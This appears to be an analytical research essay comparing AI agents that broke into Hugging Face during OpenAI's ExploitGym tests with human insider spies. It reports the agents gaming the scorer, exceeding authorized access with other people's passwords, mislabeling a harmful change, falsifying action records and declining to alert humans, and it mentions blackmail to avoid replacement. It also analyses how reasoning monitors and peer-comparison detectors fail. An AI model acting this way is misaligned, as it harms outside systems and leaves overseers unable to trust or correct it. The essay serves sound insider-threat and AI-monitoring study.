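Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had several warnings. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. In early July, after heavy use by agents crashed the package service, responders found that somebody had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed the tests on July 7. On July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced a break-in, OpenAI first found evidence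 linking its agents to the attack.

This part of the story closely resembles the human cases. People at the FBI and in Teixeira's unit also saw warning signs and treated them as minor, and evidence from outside the organization revealed how serious the problem was. OpenAI says that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This claim is plausible but made in hindsight, as is the inspector general's claim that an audit would have exposed Hanssen. OpenAI doesn't say how many false alarms the same monitoring would have raised.

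### What the agents were trying to do

Wijk and colleagues relied mainly on the messages and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works out what to do. The table shows the interests they found in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its peak hour for recruitment. An agent could express more than one interest.

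| Interest expressed | Agents |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The agents often recognized that they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was out of scope but decided to continue because its task was impossible and other agents were taking part. At least one refused to join, calling the attack malicious. A few limited what they did, for example by leaving Hugging Face's machines running when they could have deleted them.

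An earlier report by Fortune (2026), from late July, said that the models may not have considered their work cheating. It also quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and OpenAI's statement that the models had no malicious intent. An agent can intend to break into a system without intending harm, so the transcripts are consistent with Carreira's view. They are not consistent with the idea that the agents didn't know they were cheating.

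The agents fit the definition of a malicious insider fairly well at OpenAI, where they had authorized access to the package service and deliberately misused it, but at Hugging Face they were outside attackers using other people's passwords.

A human spy cares mostly about deceiving colleagues and investigators. The agents tried to fool the automated scorer and often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that the agents wanted to hide from people. Among the clearest was a harmful change to Hugging Face's code that an agent labeled as diagnostics.

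The counts in the table are rough. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The investigators had little time to check the classifications and couldn't rule out that the model had misled them. The model sometimes adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying, and its first account of the mislabeled change didn't make clear that the label was deceptive. About 7% of the transcripts also contained false records of actions, although those the investigators found were small and obvious experiments.

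### When defection isn't rare

Malicious employees are so rare that most alarms about them are false. On the message board, by contrast, 700 of the 1,200 agents (58%) joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined. At a base rate of 58%, a detector with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% would have a precision of about 96%, compared with 1.3% at the base rate in the ADAMS tests.

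However, these 1,200 agents weren't typical, because they had already found an unauthorized message board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If the total was 20,000, the 700 attackers were 3.5% of them, and the detector's precision would be about 37%.

The agents that strayed were mostly those with hopeless tasks. Although the 198 unsolved tasks made up only 22% of ExploitGym, they accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. If that figure counts each task once, the relative chance that an unsolved task came up, compared with a solved one, was

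$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700}\approx 47$$

An impossible task looks a little like a stressor on Shaw and Sellers's critical path. Their case histories couldn't show how many employees under the same stress stayed loyal, but OpenAI has records of agents that were given impossible tasks and never joined the board, so it can compare them with the agents that did.

The attack also shows how comparison with a peer group can fail. On the afternoon of July 11, most of the activity on the board concerned Hugging Face. A detector that compared each agent with others on the board would have rated the attackers as ordinary and the few agents that abstained as unusual. Comparing the attackers with agents that had never used the board would have worked much better.

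### Testing the same agent again

OpenAI could rerun its models under different conditions to see whether they would still misbehave, which nobody could do with Hanssen. After the incident, it built a test that measures how often an agent compromises systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, giving the model the instructions and surrounding software that customers use could reduce that rate by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI's report attributes this result to the ChatGPT setup in one place and to Codex, its coding product, in another, so it isn't clear which one produced it.

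Repeated tests can also put an upper limit on the rate of rare misconduct. If an agent completes 30,000 independent test runs without defecting, its rate of defection in that setting is probably no higher than 1 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, there could still be 100 incidents in a million tasks. The limit also applies only to tasks like those in the test, and the more than 100-fold drop shows how much the setting can matter.

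Agents can be copies of one model, so evidence about one is evidence about the others. If one copy has cheated on a task, another will probably cheat on the same task, whereas an engineer's theft is little evidence about a colleague. An employer could hardly suspend everyone who resembled a thief, but by July 23 OpenAI reported that it had shut down all workloads using the research model's family, apart from one version that it found later.

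The drawback is that copies tend to fail together. Suppose the correlation between any two agents' behavior is ρ. For estimating how often agents defect, *n* of them are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent agents. With 1,200 agents and an invented correlation of 0.1, that is about 10. The true correlation during the attack may have been higher, since the agents were also reading one another's messages.

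Shared errors weaken detection as well. If a detector always catches either all three copies or none, it is no more likely to catch at least one of them than to catch a single agent. A model that reviews the work of its own copies may share their blind spots, which is one reason the investigators' reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol is a concern.

### A baseline that expires

An employee's habits can last for years, but an agent's may change as soon as its owner installs a new model. If the simulated company in *Chimera* switched its agents from GPT-4o to DeepSeek V3, for example, they would work later, and a detector trained on their earlier behavior would flag nearly every evening as suspicious.

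Relearning the baseline after each change stops the false alarms, but can also make misconduct look normal. OpenAI found that agents probed systems outside their tasks more often as one training run that contributed to the research model progressed. A company that set its baseline from the later versions would treat some of this probing as ordinary work. This resembles a human insider who slowly adopts bad habits, except that a whole workforce of agents would change at once.

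### Reading an agent's reasons

A diary in which a spy explained each theft as he committed it would have been valuable to investigators. An AI agent's chain of thought is the closest equivalent, and without it the attack on Hugging Face would have looked like an attempt to steal answers. But the reason an agent gives for an act may not be what caused it.

Some agents wrote that sharing their discoveries was altruistic because it helped their peers and not themselves. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official collaboration tool, and it believes this habit spread to improvised channels, where further training rewarded it. Both explanations could be true, just as a person can be sincerely generous because of how her parents raised her. But an investigator with only the transcript would find only the agents' explanation.

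The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to examine whether specific training runs reinforced the misconduct, and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI has partly answered the first question. In one training task, an agent that had to recreate a program without seeing it found a way to copy the original and was rewarded for it. OpenAI also found that cheating became more common over the training runs behind the incident. That pattern fits OpenAI's explanation but doesn't prove it, because other things change during training too. The METR and Redwood investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse.

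The value of written reasoning also depends on how candid it is. OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their chains of thought, and many agents reasoned openly about deceiving a scorer that they expected to read their actions but not their reasoning. A model that expected people to judge its reasoning might write less candidly.

Researchers might be able to check what a model writes against its internal states, the numbers it computes between reading its input and producing its output. Wijk and colleagues couldn't do this because OpenAI had restricted access to the main model and they couldn't run it. Even with access, researchers can only show that a pattern in the internal states indicates an intention to deceive if they have examples in which they already know the intention, and the chain of thought is often their best source for that. People who study human spies also need cases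 in which the intention is already known, and have the same difficulty establishing it.

### Does an agent intend anything?

The most basic objection to the analogy is that a model may have no intentions to infer. In a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the incident a major warning shot. A reader replied that the explanation might be simpler, since communicating, hiding information or influencing the evaluator may be useful to a system trying very hard to complete a task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks, and does not call them a betrayal.

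Describing the agents in terms of goals is useful here, whether or not models have minds. Assuming that they were trying to pass an impossible test explains why they cared about the scorer, went to Hugging Face and left its machines running, and calling them disloyal adds nothing to that explanation.

A more practical difficulty is deciding what the intention belongs to. When an investigator estimates P(*I* = 1 | *x*) for an employee, *I* describes a person who will still be the same person next week. For an agent, the useful quantity is the probability of defection *D* for a model *m* in circumstances *c*, and its overall rate is

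$$P(D\mid m)=\sum_c P(c)\,P(D\mid m,c)$$

In OpenAI's experiment, changing the instructions and software around a model reduced its misconduct by a factor of more than 100, so there is no single answer to whether that model is a malicious insider. Circumstances affect people too, but employers investigate employees on the assumption that a few are spies and the rest are not.

Many human warning signs, such as debts, a drinking problem or relatives abroad, also have no obvious counterpart in an agent. Deterrence may work differently too. Hanssen claimed that a serious risk of detection would have stopped him, while some agents on the message board volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks. But the models in Anthropic's study resorted to blackmail to avoid replacement, so it would be unwise to assume that agents never protect themselves.

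Human insiders and AI agents differ most on tips, which were the most common means of detection in the fraud examiners' survey. Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts and found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none of them alerted one. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it and didn't look for one. Teixeira's colleagues kept quiet too, but at least some of them knew they had a duty to report him.
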